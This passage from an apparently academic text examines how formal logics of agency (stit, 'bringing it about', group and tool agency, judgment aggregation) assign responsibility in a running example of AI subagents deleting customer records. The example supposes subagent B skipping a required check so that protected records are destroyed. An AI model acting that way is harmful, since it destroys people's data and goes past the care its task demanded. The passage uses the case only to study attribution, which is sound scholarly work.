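After B skips the check, H's only preferred choice is to approve the list, which destroys the records. H could have rejected the list, so H deliberatively sees to the loss, and B has influenced H to bring it about. One step earlier, A's broad brief guarantees that B, following its preferences, will skip the check and so influence H. Both influences are strong, because a check by B or a narrow brief from A would have kept H's preferred choice from destroying anything.

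Other preferences give other verdicts, even if A, B and H all act in exactly the same way.

| B's preference after a broad brief | H's preference about an unchecked list | Effect of A's broad brief |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | Approve | Influences B to influence H to destroy the records |
| Check | Either | Influences B to save the records |
| Skip | Reject | Influences B to influence H to save the records |
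| None | Approve | Influences B towards neither result |

In the second row, A has influenced B to *save* the records, although B then acts against its own preference by skipping the check, and the records are lost. In the last row, B is indifferent, so both of its options count as rational and A's brief favours neither.

It is hard to find out what B prefers. Lorini and Sartor acknowledge that their logic does not explain how an agent's rational choices depend on its preferences over outcomes, so someone has to supply those choices separately. Inferring B's preference from the fact that it skipped the check would be circular. An investigator could run B many times on the same brief, which is an advantage over investigating a human clerk. But if B skipped the check in 70 runs out of 100, this could mean that it prefers skipping and sometimes acts against its preference, or that it has no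 settled preference. Only the first interpretation would mean that A influenced B to skip the check.

### Logics of "bringing it about"

In another family of logics, one agent can make another act. Stig Kanger, Ingmar Pörn and Lars Lindahl developed early versions, and Dag Elgesem developed a later one that became a standard reference. In these logics, Eₐφ means "a brings it about that φ". Carmo (2007), in *Logics for modeling (organized) collective agency*, reads EₐE_bφ as "a made b do φ" and considers it a drawback that stit excludes such control.

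Nearly all versions share four principles:

- If a brings it about that φ, then φ is true.
- If a brings it about that φ and also that ψ, then a brings it about that both are true.
- If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, a brings about one if and only if a brings about the other.
- Nobody brings about a tautology.

The founders disagreed about what E means. In Pörn's version, as Carmo summarises it, φ must be necessary for something a does, and φ might have been false without a's action. Elgesem treats agency as control directed at a goal, though the agent need not be conscious of the goal. Troquard, in *Reasoning about coalitional agency and ability in the logics of "bringing-it-about"*, gives Elgesem's example of Bob Beamon, who jumped 8.90 metres at the 1968 Olympics. Beamon probably did not intend to jump exactly that far, but on Elgesem's account he still brought it about, and by doing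 it once he showed that he was able to. Under stit, the jump would show an ability only if Beamon's choice had guaranteed that distance. Governatori and Rotolo (2005), in *On the Axiomatisation of Elgesem's Logic of Agency and Ability*, found that Elgesem's axioms were too weak to prove everything true in his intended models, but that this was easy to fix.

A model with three situations shows why EₐE_bφ is consistent in these logics. In situation 1, B destroys the records after receiving a brief from A. In situation 2, a disk failure destroys them. In situation 3, they survive. Many of these logics represent a proposition by the set of situations in which it is true, so "the records are lost" is {1, 2}. For each situation, each agent has a list of the propositions it brings about there. B's list for situation 1 contains {1, 2}, and B's other lists are empty. B therefore brings about the loss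 only in situation 1, so the proposition "B brings about the loss" is {1}. A's list for situation 1 contains {1}, so A brings it about there that B brings about the loss, and all four principles hold.

The contradiction in stit came from requiring A's choice to guarantee B's act while B could still do otherwise. The four principles don't connect A's list to B's alternatives in this way. Lorini and Sartor object that an outcome belongs to an action only if the outcome might not have happened without that action, and they think the impossibility result correctly reflects this. They also object that these logics leave out time, even though an influencing act has to come before the act it influences.

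Troquard answers that stit is better for detailed analysis of how individual choices combine, while "bringing it about" is better for larger structures, such as institutions, where listing every choice would be impractical. But in the model above, {1} was on A's list only because someone put it there. The axioms show what follows if A made B act, but they do not provide a way to find out whether A did. Someone also has to draw the stit tree, but the tree records options and results, which an investigator can often check, whereas A's list already contains the answer to the question in dispute.

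### Does whoever acts through another act too?

According to an old legal maxim, *qui facit per alium facit per se*, whoever acts through another acts in person. Chellas turned it into a principle of agency: if a sees to it that b sees to it that φ, then a sees to it that φ. The principle follows in Chellas's own logic because agents there see to all the consequences of what they see to. It is also valid in stit, which Chellas first proved without using independence. Once independence is assumed, the principle becomes trivial, because the "if" part is never true of two different agents. In the logics of bringing it about, one has to choose whether to adopt it. It fails in the model with three situations, where A makes B bring about the loss but A does not bring about the loss, because {1, 2} is not on A's list.

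Norman and Reed (2009) adopt the principle in *A Logic of Delegation*. They want to track who is responsible for a task after someone hands it over, partly to identify who contributed to a failure. They also extend the principle across time. If x is responsible for y later being responsible for achieving A, then x is responsible for A later being true.

Elgesem rejected it, writing in a passage that Troquard quotes that people do not normally consider someone the agent of a consequence "if another agent interferes in the causal chain". This resembles Hart and Honoré's view of later free and informed acts.

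Santos, Jones and Carmo (1997), in *Action concepts for describing organised interaction*, distinguish direct from indirect action. According to Troquard, they accept the principle for indirect action. For direct action, they hold instead that if a directly brings it about that b directly brings about φ, then a does not directly bring about φ. Suppose that, in the storage case, A indirectly brings it about that B indirectly brings it about that H indirectly brings about the loss. Applying the principle twice shows that A indirectly brings about the loss, and applying it once shows the same for B. This seems reasonable, but it depends on the assumption that A made B act, which the principle cannot establish.

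Under Troquard's compromise, if a makes b bring about φ, then a and b *together* bring about φ. The delegator shares in the result without having to bring it about individually. But some logicians also hold that a group brings about a result only if no smaller part of the group does. Under that condition, a and b together do not bring about φ, because b alone does. Adding the condition to the compromise therefore makes it impossible again for one agent to make another act.

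Part of the dispute may be about what E means. Carmo allows it to mean either that a brings about φ or that a is responsible for φ. The maxim is more plausible as a principle of responsibility. Blomberg distinguishes the two meanings in judging that Stringer can be blameworthy for a killing without having killed anyone. Someone who accepts this distinction can agree with Elgesem about who acted and with Norman and Reed about who is responsible.

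Obligations need separate treatment. Suppose a company obliges A to make B check the register. If A makes B check, then B checks. If a logic extends an obligation to everything that follows from fulfilling it, B is obliged to check, even if B works for another company and nobody has asked it to. Carmo calls this clearly unacceptable and suggests a logic that does not extend obligations in this way.

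### Are simultaneous choices really independent?

Independence matters most when agents act at the same moment. *Actual Cause and Chancy Causation in stit* (Sergot, 2021) gives a simple example in which it fails. Agents a and b can each stay or move to another room, but they cannot both move, as if the doorway had room for only one. So either neither moves, only a moves, or only b moves.

In this example, one agent *can* see to it that another sees to something. Suppose a moves. In every outcome where a moves, b chooses to stay, and that choice guarantees that b stays. Since b moves in another outcome, a has deliberatively seen to it that b deliberatively sees to it that b stays.

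Belnap and Perloff consider a similar case. Porthos can use a few coins to repay a debt, and Athos can use the same coins to buy meals, but they cannot both do so. They answer that this uses "can" too loosely. If Porthos has the power to repay the debt whatever Athos does, Athos cannot guarantee the meals, because he needs Porthos to leave the coins alone. By the same reasoning, neither agent in Sergot's example can guarantee that it moves. Each can only try, and the doorway determines what happens if both do. Programmers take a similar approach when two subagents need to write to the same file. Both can request a lock at the same time, and the system gives it to one of them.

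Sergot accepts that a more detailed model can often restore independence, but thinks there is sometimes good reason to treat a sequence of actions as a single step, and that independence is then unwanted. Belnap and Perloff say they also treat sequential choices as simultaneous when the order seems unimportant. This can make choices dependent when they would be independent in a more detailed model.

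Without independence, however, stit can attribute an outcome to an agent that did not cause it, as another of Sergot's examples shows. A person stands on a high building and may jump, which would be fatal. An observer may scream, but only if the person jumps. If the jump and the scream count as one step, every outcome in which the observer screams is one in which the person dies, so the observer counts as seeing to the death by screaming. Similarly, a monitoring agent that raises an alarm only during a deletion would count as having seen to the deletion. Putting the jump before the scream avoids this result, because the death is already settled when the observer screams. Sergot concludes that stit does not model causal dependence between agents' actions.

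Copies of one AI model are a harder test of independence. Suppose a company gives identical briefs to two copies of B, whose outputs always match. Both may skip the check or both may carry it out, but one cannot skip it while the other carries it out. If each copy has two options, independence fails, and no shared resource, such as a doorway or a pile of coins, explains the failure.

Belnap and Perloff thought that any real counterexample would have to be as strange as the quantum correlations that Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen described, in which separate events match perfectly though none is determined in advance. The copies' outputs don't match in this way. If the software always selects the most probable output, the brief already determines what each copy will do, so neither can do anything else. If the copies sample with separate random numbers, their outputs can differ, and independence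 holds even if they rarely do. If they use the same random numbers, drawing the numbers settles both outputs before either copy acts.

This defence preserves independence, but it implies that when the brief or the random numbers determine the copies' outputs, the copies have no choices in the stit sense and so do not see to anything. If we instead insist that each copy has two options, since the model is capable of both, then whenever both copies skip the check, each sees to it that the other sees to its own skipping, although neither has any effect on the other.

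## Which members of a group brought about a joint result?

Some results require several agents. In one of Belnap and Perloff's examples from *The Three Musketeers*, the three musketeers and d'Artagnan scrape together nine or ten pistoles, and none of them alone has seen to it that they have the money. Stit theory handles such cases by letting a set of agents be the subject of "sees to it that". The set is only a list of members, with no plans or judgments of its own, and the members need not know about one another.

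### Combining choices

A group's choice is the set of histories that belong to every member's choice. With two agents, the choices form a grid in which one agent picks the row, the other picks the column, and their joint choice is the cell where the two meet. Independence of agents ensures that no cell is empty. A group G sees to a result Q, written [G stit: Q], if Q is true on every history in the group's choice and Q was avoidable.

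Herzig and Lorini (2009), in *Logics of individual and collective intentionality*, give the example of two people looking after a plant that dies if both water it or if neither does. If only one waters it, the two together see to its survival, though neither does so alone. The person who does nothing is as much a member of the group that keeps the plant alive as the person who waters it.

In the storage case, suppose that A, B and H choose at the same time. A commits to a broad brief, B to skipping the check whatever the brief says, and H to approving whatever list arrives. Each choice alone leaves four of the eight histories open, and only h1 leads to the loss.

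| Group | Histories left open | Guarantees the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| A | h1, h2, h3, h4 | No |
| B | h1, h2, h5, h6 | No |
| H | h1, h3, h5, h7 | No |
| A and B | h1, h2 | No |
| A and H | h1, h3 | No |
| B and H | h1, h5 | No |
| A, B and H | h1 | Yes |

### Too many members

This definition is not enough to identify who did something. Suppose the company also has a payroll agent, P, which is issuing payslips at the same moment. Adding P to the group can only remove histories from the group's choice, so if the loss was certain before, it is still certain. The group {A, B, H, P} therefore also sees to the loss, and so does the set of all agents.

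Belnap and Perloff call a member *essential* to a group's seeing to Q if the group would not see to Q without that member, and *inessential* otherwise. A group *strictly* sees to Q if it sees to Q and no smaller part of it does, so every member is essential. In the simultaneous storage case, {A, B, H} strictly sees to the loss, but {A, B, H, P} does not because P is inessential.

To check that no smaller part of a group guaranteed the result, it is enough to leave out one member at a time, because any smaller part that guaranteed the result would still guarantee it with other members added back (Sergot 2008, *The logic of unwitting collective agency*). A group of twenty agents therefore needs twenty checks instead of more than a million.

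An agent may be inessential to one group but essential to another, so Belnap and Perloff also define these terms relative to the result. An agent is essential for Q if it is essential to every group that sees to Q, and a *mere bystander* if it is essential to none. P is a mere bystander to the loss. The deletion tool, T, is also a mere bystander if it has only one option, because adding it to a group then rules out no further histories.

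### Is strict joint agency something the group does?

The definition of strict joint agency requires that no smaller group saw to the result, and this negative condition creates a logical difficulty. In stit theory, a sentence describes something an agent did only if it is equivalent to saying that the agent saw to it that the sentence is true. Negative sentences often fail this test. The student who has no power over the weather does not make it rain, but she does not see to it that she doesn't make it rain. Similarly, the absence of inessential members might have been a fact about the group without being part of what the group did.

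Belnap and Perloff prove that when a group strictly sees to Q, its choice also guarantees that no smaller part of the group sees to Q. On every history that the group's choice leaves open, all the members choose as they actually did. If some smaller part guaranteed Q on one of those histories, the same choices would have guaranteed Q in the actual case too, and they did not. For achievement stit, the proof must also rule out that the smaller part settled Q at a different moment, and it uses a lemma from Chellas to do so.

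The theorem matters for orders and rules, because Belnap and Perloff hold that people can only be ordered or forbidden to do things, not to be in some condition. The theorem shows that one could order a group to do something strictly together, but Belnap and Perloff think the plain form is usually what people want. If the Queen sends four ladies-in-waiting to fetch her diamond tags, and three turn out to be enough, the ladies have still carried out the order.

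A prohibition that uses the strict form can allow what it was meant to prevent. The musketeers' captain advises the four friends not to spend more than 6,000 livres on equipment. If he meant only that they should not *strictly* see to such spending as a group, Porthos could spend more than that alone and the group would still be following the advice. Likewise, a company that forbade its agents to strictly see to the loss of customer records as a group would not have forbidden one agent to delete them alone. Strict joint agency is better suited to identifying afterwards who was involved.

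### When several groups would have been enough

In the duplicate variant, if the two subagents, B1 and B2, delete the records at the same moment, {B1} strictly sees to the loss and so does {B2}. The pair sees to it only in the plain sense, because either could drop out without preventing the loss. Belnap and Perloff have a similar example, in which two informants independently make sure that Cardinal Richelieu learns of a secret meeting. Neither informant is essential, but Belnap and Perloff think it would be wrong to call either one a free rider, because neither is a mere bystander.

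Sergot proposes counting as a contributor everyone who belongs to at least one minimal group, meaning a group that strictly sees to the result. In one of his examples, a bomb goes off if an officer and one of her designated technicians press their buttons at the same time. Officer a has technicians c and d, while officer b has only c. If all four press, the minimal groups are {a, c}, {a, d} and {b, c}, so all four are contributors. If everyone except c presses, the only minimal group is {a, d}, and b is a bystander even though she pressed her button.

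Sergot also looks for the smallest *necessary* groups. A group is necessary if the choices of all the other agents would not have guaranteed the result without it. The two kinds of group give very different pictures of the same case:

| Case | Smallest groups that guarantee the loss | Smallest necessary groups |
|---|---|---|
| Storage case, simultaneous choices | {A, B, H} | {A}, {B}, {H} |
| Duplicate variant | {B1}, {B2} | {B1, B2} |

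The "but for" test uses single agents in the right-hand column, so it identifies contributors in the storage case but none in the duplicate variant. Stit for individual agents uses single agents in the middle column, with the opposite results. Sergot proves that when the agents' choices together guarantee an avoidable result, both columns contain the same agents overall, so either can be used to find the contributors. He compares the idea to the NESS test in law, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome.

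In a 2008 report, Sergot tries several ways of identifying a single responsible group. In his example, agents push against a spring-loaded door to keep it shut, and any two are strong enough. One definition also requires that the agents outside the group do not guarantee the result themselves. When three agents push, every pair satisfies this definition. When a fourth joins in, no group does, because the other two could always have held the door. Sergot writes that this conclusion "cannot be right".

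A stronger definition requires every member of the group to be individually necessary, and at most one group can satisfy it. In the simultaneous storage case, that group is {A, B, H}. In the duplicate variant no group qualifies, so the definition fails in the same way as the "but for" test. Counting contributors seems better, although it doesn't distinguish an agent who was necessary from one who belonged to just one of fifty minimal groups.

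### Bystanders who could have contributed

Some bystanders contribute to a result. In the 2016 Brexit referendum, for example, Sergot counts both the leave voters and the abstainers as contributors. To see why, suppose that two people vote leave, one votes remain and two abstain. The two leave votes don't guarantee a win, because the other three people could all have voted remain. If we also hold the abstainers' choices fixed, remain can get at most one vote, so leave is certain to win. If just one abstainer had voted remain, the result would have been a tie.

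The remain voter is a mere bystander to the leave victory, but could have contributed to it by voting leave. Sergot calls someone who had no vote an impotent bystander. The same distinction applies to good outcomes. If A had written a narrow brief, B had skipped the check and H had approved the list, A alone would have seen to it that the records survived. B and H would have been bystanders who could have contributed, and P would have been an impotent bystander.

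An overseer who does nothing is in a similar position to the abstainers. Suppose the company adds a monitoring agent, M, which can halt any deletion but doesn't halt this one. The smallest group that guarantees the loss is now {A, B, H, M}. Anyone with a veto becomes essential to whatever they fail to stop. That seems fair if M was watching this deletion, but less fair if M had thousands of others to watch at once. The logic doesn't account for this difference.

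### Allowing for chance

If the deletion tool occasionally fails, even A, B and H together do not guarantee the loss, so under strict joint agency nobody brought it about. Sergot has a weaker notion for such cases. In his example, an agent moves a vase outside, it rains, and the vase is ruined. The agent did not guarantee the rain, but it did guarantee that the vase *might* get wet, and it could have ruled out that possibility.

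Under this weaker notion, a group is responsible for a result if the result happened, the group's choice ensured that it might happen whatever the other agents did, and this possibility was avoidable. Sergot then looks for the smallest such group. In the simultaneous storage case with an unreliable tool, that group is again {A, B, H}. This solves the problem of the tool that fails once in 1,000 runs, but it gives the same answer for a tool that works only once in 1,000 runs, because "might" covers any chance, however small.

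### Putting the choices back in order

Belnap and Perloff define joint agency only for simultaneous choices. They postpone analyzing sequential efforts by groups until theorists have a clearer account of sequential choices by one agent. Meanwhile, they treat a sequence as simultaneous where the order seems not to matter.

It matters a great deal in the storage case. By the time H's approval guarantees the loss, A and B have nothing left to decide. Any group that includes H, such as {A, B, H}, still sees to the loss in the plain sense, but A and B are now bystanders, like P.

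Treating the choices as simultaneous keeps A and B in the analysis, but H then has to approve the list before seeing it, so H cannot respond to B's failure to check. B's options also have to be the same whatever A does. We could not describe one of them as "put the customer records on the list", because B cannot do this after a narrow brief, and the grid would have an empty cell. *Completeness of coalition logics with seriality, independence of agents, or determinism* (2024) studies logics that permit such gaps. It also notes, following Sergot, that independence holds for some kinds of action, such as attempts.

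Coalition logic does not solve the problem on its own, since, as *A Logic of Inability* (2026) notes, it does not describe what a group can achieve over time. Herzig and Lorini show how to express its central claim, that a group J can ensure φ at the next moment, as ◇[J]Xφ in a version of stit with time. The formula separates possibility, choice and time, so it can be extended to describe a sequence:

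[A]X◇[B]X◇[H]X(the records are lost)

This means that A sees to it that B can then see to it that H can then see to it that the records are lost. It is true when A writes a broad brief and false when A writes a narrow one, so it gives A a definite role and preserves the order in which the agents act. But it is true on all four histories that follow a broad brief, including the three on which the records survive, so it describes the danger A created, whether or not the records were lost.

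The joint verdict returns in Broersen's logic of strategies, which lets us ask which agents' strategies together guarantee the loss. A has two strategies, B has four (a choice of response for each brief) and H has sixteen (a choice of response for each of four situations), which makes 128 combinations. In every combination that leads to the loss, the strategies of A, B and H together guarantee it, but no two of them are enough. A and B are therefore still essential, even though H now sees the list before deciding.

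This approach makes the verdict depend on what agents would have done in situations that never arose. Suppose we change the storage case so that H can put records back on a list after B's check removes them. If H's policy is to do this, A's broad brief and H's policy guarantee the loss whatever B does, and B is a mere bystander. If H's policy is to leave checked lists alone, B is essential. Excusing B for skipping the check because H would have put the records back seems too lenient.

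## Is a tool an agent?

Under stit, the deletion tool, T, did not see to the loss of the customer records, because H's approval had already settled that they would be lost. The same holds for any tool with only one possible behaviour. *Automating Agential Reasoning* (2019) studies versions of stit in which each agent has at most n choices. If n is 1, an agent sees to an outcome under Chellas stit exactly when that outcome is inevitable, so no agent deliberatively sees to anything.

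T is therefore a bystander. Its step adds no branches to the tree, so H's approval guarantees the deletion as well as the instruction to delete. What a tool does is attributed to whoever called it.

### Tools that vary

Some tools behave differently at different times without having any choice. For example, a script that fails whenever another program has a file open still has only one possible behaviour for each state of the disk.

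A tool that fails at random is harder to handle. If T occasionally fails at random, and we count the failure as chance rather than as T's choice, nobody sees to the loss. John Horty's version of group stit, which *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) uses, allows for such chance, because the agents' joint action may leave more than one outcome possible. We can instead follow Troquard and count a process that chooses at random as an agent. T then has two options, deleting and failing, and it chooses last, so when the records disappear, T alone has seen to the loss. Adding even a very rare fault to the model can therefore change the verdict from H to nobody or to T, depending on whether the modeller treats the fault as chance or as T's choice.

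A tool can also contain a language model. Suppose the company replaces T with a clean-up service in which a model reads the approved list and decides which files look safe to delete. If the model samples its output, there is as much reason to call the service an agent as there is to call B one. If the model always selects the most probable output, the service has only one option, but so would B if its model did the same. In SearchSwarm, the orchestrator starts a subagent with a function call, much as it starts a web search, so calling the service a tool doesn't determine whether it is an agent.

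### Tools that bring about their function

Porello and Troquard (2015), in *Non-normal modalities in variants of Linear Logic*, take the opposite approach and treat artefacts as a special kind of agent. Someone designs an artefact for a purpose, and the artefact brings about its function, which is a rule for turning certain inputs into a certain output. They write these rules in linear logic, in which a proof uses up its premises. For example, once a match has been struck to light a room, it is no longer available.

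In this logic, A ⊗ B means having A and B together, and A ⊸ B means that A can turn into B. As before, E means "brings it about that". The formula for a screwdriver, s, is:

E_s(screw ⊗ force ⊸ tight)

Suppose a screw is loose and a person, i, applies the right rotational force. The proof that the screw ends up tight has three steps.

1. Person i brings about the force. Whatever an agent brings about is true, so the force is available.
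2. Together, the screw and the force give screw ⊗ force.
3. The screwdriver brings about its function, so the function is available too. It turns screw ⊗ force into a tight screw.

Now suppose there are two screws and two people applying force, but only one screwdriver. In ordinary logic, "if there is a screw, it gets tightened" stays true however often we use it, so we could derive two tight screws, even from a single loose one. In linear logic, step 3 uses up the screwdriver's function, so we can derive only one tight screw. Tightening both at once requires a second screwdriver.

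Unfortunately, the formula also prevents anyone from tightening the screws one after another. Porello and Troquard consider letting proofs copy a tool's function freely, but object that real tools wear out. They instead give the screwdriver a "warranty", such as 10,000 uses in sequence, so that it can tighten three screws one after another but still not all at once.

Functions can also combine. In an electric screwdriver, the motor uses up the press of a button to produce force, and the bit then uses up that force and a loose screw to produce a tight screw.

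Two software tools can form the same kind of chain. Suppose B sends a query to a listing tool, L, and H approves the list that comes back:

E_L(query ⊸ list)
E_T(list ⊗ approval ⊸ deleted)

L turns the query into a list, and T turns the list and H's approval into a deletion. This uses up the approval, so H would have to approve again before T could delete anything else. Linear logic therefore suits one-off permissions and limited quotas. It suits data less well because software can copy a list freely. Someone therefore has to decide which inputs a tool uses up.

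These proofs establish only that the screw is tight or that the files are gone, not that the tool or its user brought this about. Porello and Troquard can specify in the function itself who brings about the result. In their example of a hanging ladder, one agent holds the ladder, another then climbs it, and as a result *the climber* brings it about that the climber reaches a certain position. We could likewise write T's function so that whoever approves a list brings about the deletion. H would then have deleted the records even though T is an agent. A function can also require two different agents, as a crosscut saw's does, and this would represent a tool that needs approval from two people.

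A logic can describe the use of a tool without treating the tool as an agent. *The Logic of Resources and Capabilities* (Bílková, Greco and colleagues, 2016) treats resources as a separate category. In this logic, an agent who has a resource and could use it to bring about a result is able to bring about that result. This fits T well, since the ability belongs entirely to the user. But someone has to decide beforehand what counts as a resource, and the clean-up service with a language model is no easier to classify here than under stit.

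### Would it adapt?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes an experiment to determine whether a system is an agent. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

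In the main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, but the floor is icy, and with probability 0.25 the mouse slips in the opposite direction. The experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, gives the mouse time to learn this, and checks whether its rule for choosing a direction changes. The experimenter then repeats the test but prevents the mouse's choice from affecting anything. If the mouse was adapting for the sake of the consequences, it should now stop.

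A similar test can show what the mouse wants. The mouse adapts to changes in the ice only because its position determines whether it gets the cheese. If its position no longer affected that, the mouse would stop caring about the ice but would still care about the cheese.

Whether a tool counts as an agent often depends on whether we include its creators. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the existing thermostat behaves as before, so it is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat *together with its design process* is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most trained AI systems the same way. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished system, because it no longer adapts.

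Applied to the kinds of component in the storage case, the test might give these results:

| Component | Change in the world | Likely response | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion script | Deleting files no longer frees space | Keeps deleting | Only with its programmer |
| Search service with fixed ranking | Users react differently to the results | Keeps the same ranking | Only with its designers |
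| Search service that retrains on clicks | Users react differently to the results | Changes the ranking | Yes, if we include the retraining |
| Subagent B | Deleting files no longer frees space, and B's brief explains this | Suggests compressing files instead | Apparently yes |

B's case is uncertain because its weights, the numbers set during training, stay fixed while it works. B's "behaviour" has changed if the word means what B does in this situation, but not if it means B's complete rule for responding to every possible brief. The first reading seems more useful here, since a human clerk who reads the same brief also adapts without retraining.

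Even if B passes, it may be an agent with respect to some results and not others. B might change its plan if it learned that deletion frees no space, but still skip the check if it learned that skipping it would destroy customer records. B would then be trying to free space, and the loss of the records would be a side effect. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025), which bases its definition of agency on the work of Kenton and colleagues, notes that AI researchers generally use looser conditions for agency than people apply to humans, so passing the test is weak grounds for blame.

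### Problems with the adaptation test

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on which variables the model includes. If the model leaves out a decision but includes its direct effects, the procedure labels those effects as decisions. An investigator whose log contains T's deletions but not H's approvals could therefore conclude that T was the agent.

The procedure can also wrongly assign two agents' decisions to a single agent, as it does in an example where a human and a robot have the same goal. The same could happen to A and B if both are trying only to free disk space. The proof that the procedure works assumes that such cases don't occur and that every agent always chooses optimally, which no real subagent does.

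MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), two of whom also worked on the original test, raise a deeper objection in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. The test requires a distinction between ordinary variables, such as where the cheese is today, and "mechanisms", such as the probability that the cheese is on the right. They point out that nobody has defined what makes a variable a mechanism. One can describe the mouse with or without mechanism variables. The two descriptions are essentially the same causal model, but the test finds an agent only in the one that includes mechanism variables.

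They replace the yes-or-no test with a score for how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. In their simpler version of the example, the mouse can see the cheese. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, one that goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. The score avoids the problem with mechanisms, but it depends only on what a system does, so a script that deletes a file if it is on the list and keeps it otherwise would also score 0.69 for the goal of following the list. That seems too high, and the adaptation test was meant to exclude exactly this sort of case.

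In *discovering agents*, an online discussion of the test, a critic asked whether a spinal reflex would count as the result of a policy. One of the original researchers replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution, as a thermostat does from its designers. The researcher hoped to define "proper agents", which can adapt without anyone redesigning or retraining them. B might count as a proper agent under that definition, but the deletion script would not.

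Perhaps no test can avoid such choices. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether a system is an agent always depends on where we draw its boundary, which causal variables we use, what counts as a meaningful goal and what counts as adapting. It borrows Niels Bohr's example of a stick, which we can treat as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings. Similarly, if we draw the boundary around H and T together, T becomes part of the agent that deleted the records. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that frame-dependence would make agency a property of a perspective and not of the system itself. An investigator can still state the boundary and variables in advance and apply them consistently to every component.

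### Who answers for false data?

A tool can return something false, and another agent may then act on it. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) addresses this case with promise theory, which starts from the idea that an agent can make promises only about its own behaviour. On this view, whoever receives something is therefore responsible for accepting it. Burgess calls this the Downstream Principle and compares it to a game of catch, in which the catcher decides whether to catch the ball.

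An AI agent is downstream of its tools when they return results, so Burgess holds that the agent must reject any that are false. A tool is also downstream of the agent's requests, so the tool's access settings are responsible for letting them through. Components that make no decisions are fully determined by their users, and an AI agent's owner is ultimately responsible for it.

Suppose B does check the list, but the register tool wrongly reports that the list contains no protected records. B accepts the report, H approves the list and T deletes the records. Under the Downstream Principle, B is responsible for accepting the report and H for accepting B's list. This is reasonable if the error was obvious, for example if the register came back empty at a company with thousands of protected records. B could also have consulted a second source, as Burgess recommends. But if the register omitted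 just one record, B could have avoided the mistake only by distrusting every answer, which would leave little point in having a register.

The principle is also too weak to support Burgess's argument. A catcher's ability to drop the ball does not show that the thrower had no part in the catch. Similarly, B's power to reject the report makes B at most partly responsible, and leaves open how much responsibility remains with whoever built or maintained the register. Burgess holds providers responsible for "serious bugs", but does not explain how serious a bug must be.

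### Where attribution ends

If the clean-up service counts as an agent, an investigator may conclude that it deleted the records and stop there. Burgess would still hold the service's owner responsible, but a test of agency alone gives no reason to look for an owner. If the service counts as a tool without choices, the investigator has to go back to H, who approved the list.

Attributing an outcome to the caller can be unfair. Suppose T has a bug that makes it delete the payroll folder every time it runs. H approves a list that doesn't include the folder, and T deletes the folder anyway. Under stit, H saw to the loss, because the approval guaranteed it and H could have rejected the list. T's programmer did not see to it, because the folder would have survived if H had rejected the list.

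The adaptation test can lead back to the programmer, who gave the script its purpose, most clearly for the script's intended effects. The programmer would have written different code if deleting files did not free space. The bug serves no purpose, so its effects are accidental by this test. Holding the maker responsible for the loss of the payroll folder requires a rule about defects, such as product liability, which does not depend on whether the tool is an agent.

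## Can a whole system act, and can a member act for it?

Under strict joint agency, a group is only a list of agents whose choices combine. In everyday speech, though, people say that a company wants to enter a market or that a court rejected an argument, and they keep saying so after the staff or the judges have changed. Some philosophers hold that such statements can be literally true, because an organised group can be an agent in addition to its members. If so, the company in the storage case, or the system made up of A, B, H and T, might itself have deleted the records.

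### A vote among three subagents

The case for group agents draws on a problem with voting. Suppose the company replaces B with three subagents that vote on every file. The company's policy is to delete a file if and only if it is unused and backed up. The subagents have read different logs, and they vote on one file as follows.

| | The file is unused | The file is backed up | Delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
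| Subagent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subagent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Subagent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each subagent's votes fit the policy, but the majority votes do not. The group accepts that the file is unused and backed up, yet declines to delete it. The system keeps the file if it goes by the votes on deletion, but deletes it if it goes by the votes on the two premises.

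Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, repeat an example in which three judges must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Two judges find that the contract was valid and two find that the defendant's conduct would break such a contract, but only one finds both. List and Pettit call the general problem the discursive dilemma because it can arise in any group that bases its decisions on reasons.

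In another of their examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. A majority accepts each of the three premises (the danger is serious, the device works, the loss of pay is bearable), but every employee rejects one of them and so votes against the plan. If the group follows the majority on each premise, it adopts a plan that all its members opposed.

The same could happen with files if there were a third premise, "no rule requires us to keep the file", and each subagent rejected a different premise. All three would vote to keep the file, but a system that counts only the votes on premises would delete it. Strict joint agency would attribute the deletion to all three together, because each premise would have exactly the two votes it needed.

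### The impossibility theorem

A different voting rule would not solve the problem. List and Pettit assume that each member's judgments are complete (for every proposition under consideration, the member accepts either it or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the member also accepts whatever follows, among those propositions, from what it accepts). They look for a procedure that turns the members' judgments into group judgments with the same three properties, and they set three conditions:

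- **Universal domain:** the procedure works for every possible combination of such individual judgments.
- **Anonymity:** it makes no difference which member holds which set of judgments.
- **Systematicity:** the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

They prove that no procedure meets all these requirements if a group of two or more has to judge two independent propositions, their conjunction and the negation of that conjunction.

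The votes in the table are enough for a proof with three subagents. Under the company's policy, "delete it" means "the file is unused and backed up". Three propositions have two supporters each: "the file is unused", "the file is backed up" and "do not delete it". Anonymity and systematicity together require the procedure to treat propositions with equal support alike, so it must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects them, completeness requires the group to accept "delete it", because it has rejected "do not delete it". But "delete it" implies that the file is unused, which the group has also rejected. Universal domain requires the procedure to handle these votes.

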